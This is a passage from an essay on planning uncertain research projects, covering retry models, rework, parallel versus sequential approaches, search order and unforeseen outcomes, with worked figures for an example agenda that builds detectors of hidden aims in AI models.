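Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, a person either reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts or creates a new one, whose quality is random. The better the old version, the more likely the person is to keep it. If *k* is below a threshold, the person loses good versions and quality soon stops improving. Above the threshold, attempts keep getting better and quicker. With the settings in their illustrations,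 a person who remembers only the last attempt stagnates, one who remembers the last two keeps improving, and one who remembers the last three does as well in the long run as one who remembers them all.

The model implies that people who eventually succeed take less and less time between failures, and the data fit this. For NIH applicants who eventually won a grant, the interval shrank roughly in line with n^(−0.35), where n is the number of failures, which makes the second interval about 22 per cent shorter than the first. People who never succeeded showed no such trend. The two groups scored similarly on their first attempts, but the successful group had improved by the second.

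The timing of an applicant's first three failures predicted eventual success with an AUC of nearly 0.7. Given one applicant who eventually succeeded and one who didn't, the prediction would rank the successful one higher about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is impressive for so little information, but too weak to justify cancelling a project on its own.

These results are also hard to use for deciding when to stop, because the unsuccessful group consists of people who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. Nobody knows how many would have succeeded if they had continued, and some may have been slow to reapply because they were already losing interest. Long runs of failures could also arise if some people had worse odds than others throughout. Yin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences of this kind in first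 attempts, but their test could have missed differences that affect later attempts.

The model's main limitation for alignment research is that it assumes no approach is hopeless. A new version of any component always has some chance of being excellent, so a person who remembers enough will keep improving. But an alignment team could get quicker and more skilled at building a detector for a signal that doesn't exist. Shorter intervals between attempts are therefore better evidence that a team is learning than that its approach can work. If the attempts are getting neither quicker nor better, a retry loop with constant odds probably overstates the chance of success.

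### Rework in engineering

Engineers have modelled repeated work in more detail. Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design*, use a design structure matrix, a grid that lists a project's tasks both down the side and across the top. The entries give the chance that finishing one task will force the team to repeat another. From these chances and a fixed duration for each task, the model calculates the expected duration of the whole process and helps identify which task to do first.

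The order of tasks can matter a lot. Suppose a team must choose which aims to plant in its test models, which takes two months, and train a detector, which takes four. Each time the team chooses the aims after training the detector, there is a 0.5 chance that it must retrain the detector. Each time it trains the detector after choosing the aims, there is a 0.2 chance that it must choose the aims again. Starting with the aims takes 6.9 months on average, and starting with the detector takes 8.4.

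In this example, the chance of a repeat never changes, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary loop. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* presents a related model that predicts whether repeated work will converge quickly or slowly and which features of a design will need many rounds. Slower convergence can greatly increase the total work. The total is twice the work of the first round if each round creates half as much work as the one before, and ten times if each creates nine tenths as much.

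*Modeling impacts of process architecture on cost and schedule risk* (Browning and Eppinger, 2002) simulates the preliminary design of an uncrewed combat aircraft. The team may have to repeat a task if its inputs change, and an improvement curve represents the effect of practice. Lukas, Gärtner and colleagues (2007) report in *A Simulation Model to Predict Impacts of Alterations in Development Processes* that this model allows only one iteration. They add that a later model by Cho and Eppinger allows several, each with less work, but keeps the chance of another iteration constant.

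Lukas and colleagues lower that chance each time, assuming that the quality of the results improves. They applied their model to a power-train control unit at DaimlerChrysler, a project with 17 tasks. The test drive, for instance, had an initial 0.6 chance of sending the engineers back to the software. The simulation gave an average of about 760 working days, close to the actual duration of about three years. This is only modest support for the model, because the inputs came from finished projects and the company's own experts, and the comparison covers a single process.

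They also found that spending longer on some tasks could shorten the whole project. When they gradually lengthened three development tasks and reduced the chance of having to repeat them, the project's average duration fell to about 710 days. This result depends on their assumption about how much extra care reduces rework, but an alignment team could consider whether slowing down would help its own attempts. Three careful attempts may be better than five hurried ones, especially if a hurried failure doesn't show whether the approach or the execution was at fault.

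These engineering models are useful for estimating how long a team will take to finish something it can certainly build, but much less useful for deciding when to give up, because they assume that the work always converges.

### When to stop retrying

Whether to try again depends on the chance that the next attempt will work, the value of success and the cost of trying. Suppose an attempt costs 15 per cent of what success would be worth. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.3 chance of success, the team should continue for as long as it can afford to. With the possibly hopeless approach, the second attempt is just worth making, with a 0.171 chance of success, but the third isn't, with a chance of 0.083.

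Looking only one attempt ahead is enough when the chance of success can only fall, but it can mislead a team that is learning. If each attempt costs 35 per cent of the value of success, a first attempt with a 0.3 chance does not seem worth making on its own. But early attempts can be worthwhile because they improve the later ones. If the chance rises to 0.4 on the second attempt and 0.5 on the third, a team willing to make up to three attempts has a 79 per cent chance of success. It would need 2.12 attempts on average, at a cost of 74 per cent of the value of success.

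A fixed limit, such as Enlow and Pritsker's three rejected proposals, is easy to enforce but may stop a project too early or too late. After three failures, the possibly hopeless approach has less than a 4 per cent chance of succeeding on the next attempt, while the learning team's chance might be above 50 per cent. Before the first attempt, a team would do better to set the lowest chance of success that would justify another. After each failure, it can ask people with no stake in the approach to estimate the next attempt's chance of success, and compare their estimates with this minimum.

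Researchers have good reason to raise the estimated chance of success if they know why the last attempt failed and a two-week test shows that the repair works. Having learned a lot is a much weaker reason, because they can learn a great deal from an approach that will never work.

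## Trying alternative approaches in sequence or in parallel

In GERT, the planner chooses the *policy*, which is a rule for deciding which approach to start, continue or stop, given what has happened so far. Simulating the network therefore evaluates that one policy and doesn't search for a better one.

Coolen, Wei and colleagues, in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, define a policy in much the same way, but add that each decision may use only information available at the time. A policy can therefore include "try B once A has failed" but not "try B if A is going to fail". They draw a policy as a tree in which each activity has one arrow for success and one for failure, each leading to the next activity or to the end of the project. If the project's success is worth V, the expected profit is V times the chance of success, minus the sum of each activity's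 cost times the chance that the team reaches it.

### Two policies for the example agenda

The policy so far has been to try approach A first and start approach B only if A fails. The team could instead start both at month 6, as soon as it has formulated the problem. When one approach works, the team tests it at scale and stops work on the other. If one fails, the other continues. The agenda ends if both fail or if the method fails the test at scale. The calculation assumes that A and B are independent and that there are enough staff for two full teams.

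B finishes at month 24, while attempts at A finish at months 18, 30, 42 and so on. There are three ways to succeed by month 36:

- *Month 24.* The first attempt at A works and the method passes the test: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.
- *Month 30.* The first attempt at A doesn't work, but B does, and its method passes: 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.105.
- *Month 36.* The first attempt at A fails repairably, B fails, the second attempt at A works and the method passes: 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054.

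These add up to 0.339, compared with 0.252 when B has to wait. The eventual chance of success stays at 0.375. A eventually works with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, so at least one works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. There is still only one test, with a 0.6 chance of passing, and 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375.

Working in parallel takes more work in total, measured here in team-months (one team working for one month). Formulating the problem takes 6. B takes 12 by the time A's first attempt gives a result and another 6 if that attempt hasn't worked, or 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 16.2 on average. The first attempt at A takes 12. A second attempt starts with probability 0.4 and lasts 6 months if B works in the meantime and 12 if it doesn't, which adds 0.4 × (6 + 0.75 × 6) = 4.2. A third starts with probability 0.12, and from then on A needs 20 more team-months on average, which adds 2.4.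 The test adds 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. The average total is 44.55 team-months, compared with 38.75 in sequence.

A compromise is to start B at month 18 if the first attempt at A hasn't worked, even if A can still be repaired.

| When B starts | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 60 | No limit | Team-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When A is dead | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.375 | 38.75 |
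| After A's first failure | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.375 | 41.07 |
| Together with A | 0.180 | 0.339 | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.375 | 44.55 |

For a deadline of month 48, the compromise works as well as starting B immediately and uses 3.5 fewer team-months. It doesn't help with a deadline of month 36, because there isn't enough time to develop and test B.

A fair comparison also has to let each policy stop when it can no longer meet the deadline. If success after month 36 is worthless, a team working in sequence should never start B, and should give up on A after two attempts. It would then use 25.3 team-months for the same 0.252 chance of success. Parallel teams following the same rule would use 41.8. Raising the chance of success by 8.7 percentage points therefore takes 16.5 extra team-months, rather than the 5.8 calculated from the table.

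Starting A and B together helps less if they can fail for the same reason. In the earlier version of the agenda where A may be hopeless but B is unaffected, starting both at once raises the chance of success by month 36 from 0.216 to 0.312. If A and B depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance rises only from 0.216 to 0.258, because B tends to fail in the same runs as A.

Besides an extra arrow, the parallel version needs the inclusive-or rule at the node for "a method works" and the "and" rule at the node for "both have failed". The program must also cancel the other approach once one works, or it will count work that nobody does.

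### When parallel development pays

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued for running competing projects in the early, cheap stages of a development programme. He thought this was most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

His better-known 1961 article illustrates this with a fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011) works through the numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, it reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The designs are independent, and the air force completes only one, choosing a good one if it has any.

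With n prototypes at once, the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second lowers these to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third raises the cost to $90.8 million but cuts the time to 46.5 months, which is worth it if a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed.

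Scherer objects that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of building prototypes one after another until one turns out well. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs only $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Building three in parallel saves about 19 months and costs $10.4 million more, or roughly $0.5 million for each month saved. That is still worth paying at Nelson's cost of delay, but parallel work is no longer both cheaper and faster.

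The example agenda fits Nelson's conditions poorly. Developing B takes 18 team-months, three times as long as the test that follows, so B is hardly a quick prototype. His argument would be stronger for a two-month pilot of B alongside the first attempt at A, if researchers could tell from the pilot whether B was worth continuing.

Policies that mix parallel and sequential work often do better than either approach alone. Scherer describes an earlier calculation in which each project has a 0.05 chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan schedules 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods and stops at the first success. It starts small because an early success makes the later, larger batches unnecessary.

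In another of his calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 0.01 chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all trials have to take place in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66 per cent chance of success. Spreading them over two years raises the planned number to 174 and the chance of success to 83 per cent. The expected number of trials rises much less, from 108 to about 123, because the second batch often isn't needed. Allowing a third or fourth year adds little profit. An alignment funder won't have 174 independent approaches, but can still benefit from checking the first results before paying for everything.

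### Which approach to try first

If only one approach can run at a time, the order matters. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives a simple rule for the best order. It models the options as closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening, a known delay and an uncertain reward. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

Each box gets an index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking that reward and opening the box. Without discounting, the index z solves c = E[max(x − z, 0)], where c is the cost of opening the box and x is the uncertain reward inside. At this z, the expected amount by which the reward exceeds z equals the cost. The searcher opens the box with the highest index first, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds the index of every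 unopened box.

His example has two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because its index is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. The company can stop if omega succeeds and try alpha if it fails, which gives an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but it shows that the approach worth most on its own isn't always the best one to try first.

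When every approach has the same goal and either succeeds or fails, the index without discounting becomes z = R − c/p, where R is the value of success, c is the effort the approach takes, and p is its chance of success. The searcher should therefore start with the approach that has the lowest c/p. Suppose a long shot takes 6 team-months and has a 0.1 chance of success, while a more promising approach takes 40 team-months and has a 0.5 chance. The ratios are 60 and 80, so the searcher should try the long shot first. That order takes 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 team-months on average, while the reverse order takes 40 + 0.5 × 6 = 43.

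In the example agenda, A takes 23 team-months on average, including repairs and any test, and leads to success with probability 0.3, a ratio of about 77 team-months per unit of success probability. B takes 19.5 team-months and has a 0.15 probability of success, a ratio of 130. The team is therefore right to begin with A, and should turn to B only if success is worth more than 130 team-months. If it is, then under the same rule the team should also try B after A's method has failed the test at scale, provided the two test results are independent. The team can't do this under the present policy. Allowing it would raise the eventual probability of success from 0.375 to 0.405, and the average effort from 38.75 to 42.65 team-months.

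Weitzman acknowledged that his rule requires independent rewards and doesn't allow parallel search, a fixed deadline, or abandoning an approach halfway through. He thought it plausible that, when approaches are related, the searcher should favour one that reveals something about the others, but he knew of no simple general rule for this. Adam's *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (1999) extended the reservation-price rule to searchers who learn as they search, for a large class of learning rules.

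### Scheduling work that may fail

An approach usually has several steps, all of which must succeed. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) studies projects that end if any activity fails. It looks for the schedule with the highest expected net present value, which gives less weight to later costs and payments.

Suppose an approach needs both a new detector and a set of test models, and the team can start with either. The detector takes 12 team-months and has a 0.3 chance of working. The models take 6 and have a 0.9 chance. Starting with the detector takes 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 13.8 team-months on average, and starting with the models takes 6 + 0.9 × 12 = 16.8. Doing both at once always uses 18 team-months, but finishes in 12 months instead of 18 if both work. When required steps can be done in any order, and ignoring discounting, the average work is lowest if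 the team starts with the step that has the lowest ratio of work to chance of failure, because the team then tends to discover a failure before doing much work. Real projects also have steps that must precede others. De Reyck and Leus prove that their problem is then NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. They find optimal schedules with a branch-and-bound algorithm, which discards whole groups of schedules once it can show that none of them is the best.

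In their model, one failure ends the project because there is no fallback. *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments* (Creemers, De Reyck and Leus, 2015) adds alternative technologies and random durations. Its algorithm uses a form of dynamic programming to determine which alternatives to explore and when.

In the example agenda, if success is worth 200 team-months whenever it comes, working in sequence has an expected profit of 0.375 × 200 − 38.75 = 36.25 team-months, compared with 30.45 for starting A and B together. Parallel work can be the better choice only if earlier success is worth more. It brings the average success forward from month 35.6 to month 30.5. Multiplied by the 0.375 chance of success, this saves 1.92 months per agenda but uses 5.8 more team-months. Starting both together is therefore worthwhile if each month's delay lowers the value of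 success by more than about three team-months.

Coolen and colleagues study alternatives that share one scarce resource, such as a machine or a person with rare expertise, so only one activity can run at a time. They group the activities into modules, and a module succeeds when any activity in it does. They show that the search for an optimal policy can ignore any policy that continues after every alternative in a module has failed, tries another alternative after one has worked, or gives up immediately after a success.

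If outcomes are independent, there is always an optimal policy in which later decisions don't depend on how many attempts a completed module took. A team that needed two tries at an early step has no reason, just because of that, to allow fewer tries at a later one, since it can't recover the resources it has already used.

### Recent extensions

Weitzman's searcher either opens a box or leaves it closed, but researchers can often tell partway through that an approach is going badly. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models progress as a quantity that fluctuates randomly, rises faster with effort, and has to reach a target. If other approaches are available, the manager can pay a fixed cost to reset the project, and the best contract calls for a reset whenever progress falls below a certain level. For the example agenda, this would mean replacing "stop A when it is dead" with "stop A when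 it is far enough behind". The difficulty is measuring progress. A detector's accuracy on small models might work as a measure, but it could rise steadily for an approach that will fail on large ones.

*Active Product Development* (2025) also lets a developer start again after a setback, without assuming a fixed set of product types. In *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), the stages come in a given order and the searcher can pay for several of them in advance. Prepayment makes the later stages cheaper to reach, which raises the value of continuing. For example, an alignment team that has already bought computing time for three attempts should be more willing to make the third than a team that would have to pay for it now. A planner comparing policies should therefore count only the costs it could still avoid by stopping.

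Planners still need to know the main risks. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) describes GERT and dynamic programming as tools for risks that managers have identified but whose outcome is uncertain. Finding approaches that nobody has yet named is a separate problem.

### The atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb programme is a famous case of parallel research. According to Scherer, the authorities initially supported five ways of producing the fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. Four continued into production. The programme also worked on two bomb designs until the end of the war. The gun-type uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and the plutonium implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki.

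The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942. Under a sequential policy, the project could easily have started with the centrifuge and lost most of a year. Gaseous diffusion contributed to the Hiroshima bomb, but in combination with electromagnetic separation, which had not been one of the favourites. Stopping every other method as soon as one worked might have ruled out this combination. Combining approaches A and B could also help, since a detector that used both a model's internal activity and its behaviour might pass a test that neither approach would pass alone.

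This is one success, by a wartime government for which delay was extremely harmful. The $100 million for each method was an early estimate, not the final cost. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel approaches, so we can't tell from famous successes how often the extra spending is wasted.

Parallel work also gives no protection once it stops. Acquisition Talk's *Staats testimony on prototyping and parallel undocumented development* (2018) makes this point about the F-35 fighter, for which Boeing built a competing prototype that flew in 2000. F-35 development then continued for more than 18 years with no alternative. This wouldn't matter in Nelson's example, because every design eventually works. But 40 per cent of methods in the example agenda fail the test at scale, so it might be better to keep the losing approach going until the test is over.

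### Dividing scarce talent

A common objection to parallel work is that it splits a small pool of good researchers, and that two teams learn less from each other than one team would learn by trying the approaches in turn. This objection is serious for alignment if only a few people can do the work. According to Coolen and colleagues, early work by Creemers and others on alternative technologies ignored limits on resources. The comparison of A and B above also ignores them.

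If the example agenda had one team to divide between A and B, and half a team took twice as long, the first result from A would come at month 30. The chance of success by month 36 would fall to 0.180, below the 0.252 for working in sequence. Suppose instead that a funder can hire a second team, but spreading the best people across both lowers each approach's chance of working by a fifth, to 0.24 per attempt for A and 0.20 for B. Parallel work would still be ahead of sequential work at month 36, with 0.281, but it would be behind by month 48, and its eventual chance of success would be only 0.312.

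The learning lost by working in parallel matters even later. If the lessons of A's failure raised B's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.4, but only for a team that waited for them, the sequential policy would have an eventual chance of success of 0.42. Parallel work would still be slightly ahead at month 48 (0.361 to 0.353) but would fall behind by month 60.

The usual reply is that parallel teams can learn from each other while they work. Acquisition Talk describes how information flows between competing design teams and each corrects the other's errors. Scherer likewise finds that learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for parallel work, but that learning from completed projects favors working in sequence. *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025) reports that parallel work speeds up early learning in a simulated project,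 and that sequential work is slower but more predictable. However, the simulation compares schedules for the tasks of one project, not rival approaches.

The reply works only if the teams exchange results, which competitors for the same grant may be reluctant to do. Teams that work more closely and share their methods may also start to make the same mistakes. A funder could reduce this risk by having the teams exchange data and failed experiments while each keeps its own explanation of why its approach should work.

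## Allowing for routes and obstacles nobody has listed

So far, every policy for the example agenda chooses between approaches A and B, because the network contains no others. But a project may succeed by a method nobody had thought of when it began, or fail for a reason nobody had foreseen. Enlow and Pritsker wrote that managers do not know in advance exactly which combination of activities will lead to a solution, and they doubted that only one would. They dealt with this by giving each activity a probability, which helps only if the network includes the right activities.

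### What a missing branch does to the forecast

The probabilities of the listed outcomes at each node add up to 1, so any unlisted outcome has a probability of zero and never appears in a simulated run. The forecast will be wrong if an unlisted route is likely to lead to success, or an unlisted obstacle is likely to prevent it, however carefully the team estimated the listed branches. Replacing single probabilities with ranges doesn't help, because this only moves probability among the listed outcomes.

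Pich and colleagues make the same point more formally. They call a team's list of possible events "payoff adequate" if, for any given action, all the situations grouped into one event give the same payoff. They call the team's causal model "transition adequate" if the true result of every action lies within the event that the model predicts. Critical path planning, GERT and decision trees assume both kinds of adequacy. In the example agenda, the team might group all models with a planted aim into one event. If some of them can recognise a test, and a detector works only on those that can't, the list isn't payoff adequate.

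Omitting routes makes the forecast too pessimistic and omitting obstacles makes it too optimistic, with no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The example agenda has a 0.375 chance of eventual success. If an unlisted approach has a 0.2 chance of working whenever the listed ones fail, the chance of success rises to 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If instead an unlisted obstacle would prevent one in five of the successes in the model, the chance falls to 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. If both are true, and the obstacle doesn't affect the unlisted approach, the chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

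Unlisted obstacles and routes also affect different dates. An obstacle can prevent even the earliest successes, while a route usually helps later, since someone has to find and develop it. If the network omits both, the agenda's true chance of success by month 24 would be 0.144 instead of 0.180, although its eventual chance would be higher than the network's estimate. A forecast from an incomplete network may therefore overstate the chance of success within two years and understate it within ten.

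Some obstacles only delay a project. *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006) describes Circored, a plant in Trinidad that used a radically new process to turn ore into iron. Its owners managed the known risks carefully, but when they moved from laboratory tests to an industrial plant, dust circulated where it shouldn't have and material stuck to the pipe walls. It took two years of trial and error to make the plant run steadily. If every success in the example agenda came two years later, the eventual chance of success would stay at 0.375, but the chance of success by month 48 would fall from 0.326 to 0.180.

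### A branch for "something else"

The easiest remedy is to add a residual branch, "something else", to each uncertain step. Suppose the planner gives this branch a probability of 0.1 for each attempt at A, for B and for the test at scale, and multiplies the other probabilities by 0.9 so that each step's total is still 1. An attempt at A now works with probability 0.27, B works with probability 0.225, and the method passes the test with probability 0.54. The chance that something unlisted happens at some point is 0.25.

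The planner then has to decide where these residual branches lead. The agenda's chance of success falls from 0.375 to 0.279 if they all lead to abandonment, and rises to 0.529 if they all lead to success. This range is wide, and the residual branches provide no basis for judging which end is nearer the truth. Separate branches for an unexpected obstacle, an unexpected delay and an unexpected opportunity would be more useful, although the team would then need a probability for each.

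A planner could estimate these probabilities from past records if earlier teams had listed the possible outcomes of each step before starting it. Suppose that 4 out of 20 completed steps had an outcome that nobody had listed. This suggests a residual probability of 0.2, but with so few steps the true figure could easily be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.44. The planner also needs to know what happened next in those four cases. Reconstructing the lists afterwards is risky, because people who know how a step ended tend to think they would have listed that outcome.

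Without records, a team can still look for the steps where the residual should be largest. Pich and colleagues recommend noting vague worries, such as a feeling that regulation might matter in some unknown way. Loch and colleagues suggest dividing a project into smaller problems and looking for gaps in the team's knowledge of each. They point out that people unknowingly assume a fixed value for any factor they haven't recognised. The team in the example agenda may know a lot about training small models but very little about how a hidden aim would appear in a large one. In that case, the test at scale needs a larger residual than the first attempt at A.

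Loch and colleagues tried this at a startup, Escend Technologies, and correctly predicted which areas would contain surprises. INSEAD Knowledge's *What to do when everything changes* describes what seems to be the same exercise, in which the company's head divided the business into as many as ten parts and found large gaps in only two. This is one case, and Bailey, who divided the business, co-authored the study. Even if the method works elsewhere, it only shows where a surprise is likely and doesn't give a probability for the branch.

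### A rate at which new approaches appear

A residual branch doesn't show when a new approach might turn up. For that, the planner can assume that new approaches appear at random, with an average of *m* months between them. The chance that at least one appears within *t* months is then:

1 − exp(−t/m)

Suppose all the known routes have failed by month 48. A new approach, once found, takes 24 months and has a 0.3 probability of working and passing any final test. To succeed by month 120, the team has to find the approach by month 96, which gives it 48 months to search. If new approaches appear every five years on average, the chance of finding one in time is 1 − exp(−48/60) = 0.551. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a 0.165 chance of success. If they appear every 20 years on average, the chance of success is 0.054.

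| Average time between new approaches | Chance of finding one by month 96 | Chance of success by month 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.865 | 0.259 |
| 5 years | 0.551 | 0.165 |
| 10 years | 0.330 | 0.099 |
| 20 years | 0.181 | 0.054 |

The chance of success depends largely on the assumed rate at which new approaches appear. With an average wait of five years, halving the development time to 12 months would raise the chance only from 0.165 to 0.190. These calculations include only the first new approach. If the team could develop every new approach as soon as it appeared, the chance of success would be 0.213 with a five-year average wait and 0.058 with a 20-year one.

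In the full example agenda, replacing abandonment with a search of this kind raises the chance of success by month 120 from 0.375 to 0.485 if new approaches appear every five years, or to 0.413 if they appear every 20 years. This assumes that somebody pays for the search after the original plan has failed.

To estimate the rate, a planner could list the distinct approaches to the problem and the dates on which researchers first proposed them. This list will be very short. If a field has produced two new approaches in ten years, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 1.4 years to 41 years. The corresponding chances of success by month 120 run from 0.28 to 0.03. The planner also has to decide when a variation on an old idea counts as a new approach. Finally, a rate from the years when ten people worked on the problem may be much too low if a hundred work on it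 now.

The 0.3 is even harder to support. Experts can examine a particular approach to estimate its chance of working, but they can't do this for one that doesn't exist. The only direct evidence is the share of earlier approaches that worked, and in a young field that share might be zero out of four.

A model with a discovery rate also needs a deadline or a spending limit. Otherwise every run eventually succeeds, however low the rate, as happens in a loop whose only exit is success. The modeller can also set some runs at the start so that no approach will ever work.

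### Redrawing the network at reviews

A team can also accept that its first drawing is incomplete and redraw it at set dates. Enlow and Pritsker recognised that managers can change a project's structure at a review, as well as its probabilities. In their example, they review two projects at the start and after three and six periods. At the last review, one project keeps looping within the second phase of defining its problem, so they raise the probability of one branch inside that phase to 0.6 and set two alternatives at 0.2 each. They leave the drawing unchanged, but a review would also have to add and remove branches to deal with unlisted outcomes.

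Pich and colleagues give an example from Ladera Ranch, a large construction project in Southern California. The team knew that the soil might be wetter or less stable than expected, but preparing a separate plan for every combination of conditions would have taken too long, so it met weekly and replanned as it learned more. Occasionally the workers found prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which altered the whole operation. Pich and colleagues explain that replanning for wet soil used the team's existing model of the project, whereas a rare species required a new one. They add that the weekly meetings stopped people from passing off their mistakes as unforeseen events.

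An alignment team could keep a similar record by noting, at each review, whether the latest result appeared on the previous drawing of the network. The team needs no historical data to start, and after several years it could use the record to estimate a residual probability and a rate of discovery.

Reviews also test the original forecast. If a network is complete and its probabilities are correct, new information should raise some forecasts and lower others, with an average change of zero. In the example agenda, the three possible forecasts after the first attempt at A have a probability-weighted average of 0.375, the same as the forecast before the attempt. If a funder's forecasts persistently fall on average, its networks may be missing obstacles, or the original probabilities may have been too high. A persistent rise would suggest missing routes or original probabilities that were too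 low.

But redrawing the network later doesn't help a funder who has to choose between two agendas now. Redrawing can also keep a failing agenda going. Suppose A and B have both failed, and the team adds a new approach, C, with a 0.3 chance of working on small models and a 0.6 chance of then passing the test at scale. The forecast rises from zero to 0.18. That may be a real improvement, but a team about to lose its funding has a strong reason to find a new approach. The safeguards suggested for retries, an outside estimate and a limit set in advance, therefore matter here too.

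### Planning, trial and error, and parallel trials

Some decisions don't require a precise forecast. Pich and colleagues distinguish three ways of managing a project. *Instructionism* means deciding in advance what to do in each foreseeable situation. GERT and plans with several fallbacks both belong in this category. *Learning* means noticing that events don't fit the plan and changing the model of the project. *Selectionism* means trying several approaches and choosing the best after seeing the results.

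Planning in detail works if the team knows what could happen and roughly how its actions affect the result. Pich and colleagues call it ambiguity when a team is unaware of something important, and complexity when it knows all the relevant factors but can't work out how they interact. In either case, they recommend learning, parallel trials or both, depending on urgency and cost. But they admit that nobody had precise rules for choosing, and that their theory still needed empirical tests. They also argue that there are no other basic strategies, citing the fact that evolution has produced the same ones, but this analogy doesn't prove the claim.

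Their advice implies that a research team should plan only the next few tasks in detail and leave time for replanning. It should also judge people partly by how well they solve problems, because a target set at the beginning may become irrelevant. In parallel trials, everyone should share the reward for success, so that rival teams have a reason to exchange results.

*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, by Sommer and Loch (2004), compares trial and error with parallel trials in a simulation. It models a project as a search across a landscape in which each point is a combination of design choices and its height is the payoff. A team looks for improvements nearby, so it may get stuck on a small hill when there is a mountain elsewhere. If the team knows all the relevant factors, a more complex project justifies more parallel trials, because starting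 them from different places makes it more likely that one will reach the mountain.

Unforeseen factors can reverse this result. If the trials leave out an important condition of real use, the winner may not be the best design. As complexity grows, the trials can become less informative, so the best number of trials may fall. In the simulation, trial and error works better when a team faces unforeseen factors and can't test its designs under realistic conditions.

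Detectors of hidden aims may well be in this position, because a funder can compare A and B on small models but not yet on the large ones that matter. The simulation therefore supports either keeping both approaches until they have been tested on large models or developing one while leaving room to change its aims and methods.

*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) also offers some field evidence, from 58 startups in Shanghai. Planning was sufficient when complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were both low. Trial and error had the highest potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When both were high, parallel trials were preferable, but only if the company could wait to choose until it knew how each option performed in the market.

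The results fit the theory, but 58 companies is a small sample for comparing several strategies under several conditions, and companies that chose different strategies may have differed in other ways. Startups can also change what counts as success. Loch and colleagues mention Java, which Sun Microsystems intended for controlling household devices but which became a programming language for the web. If an alignment team sets out to detect hidden aims and instead invents a faster way to train models, the invention may be valuable, but the team has not solved its original problem. Evidence from startups may therefore overstate the benefits of trial and error for a team with a fixed goal.

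A survey of Israeli telecom startups suggests that people don't naturally adopt the recommended strategies. Loch, Sommer and two colleagues approached 100 companies and 51 responded, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article. Only 40 per cent of those facing little risk or complexity did detailed formal planning. The researchers judged that companies facing more uncertainty planned too much and ran too few parallel trials, though the article reports no figures on whether companies that planned less did better. Still, the survey is a warning against responding to uncertain later branches by spending months refining the network. Sommer thinks detailed planning beyond the next milestone is fairly pointless in such cases and can make a company miss new opportunities.

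A project can also use both trial and error and parallel trials. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, examines the Manhattan Project as a case of parallel work under such uncertainty. The project combined gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, a route that a simple network would miss if it showed the production methods as alternatives of which only one could be used.

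### How long comparable problems stayed open

The most radical remedy is to discard the network and ask how often people have solved similar problems. A historical rate accounts for unforeseen routes and obstacles because they affected whether and when people solved those problems. The planner needs to know when each problem arose and when, if ever, someone solved it, but not how.

Mathematics has unusually clear records of this kind. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a list of conjectures that AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. To include conjectures that were still open, it uses a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each one for as long as it has been under observation.

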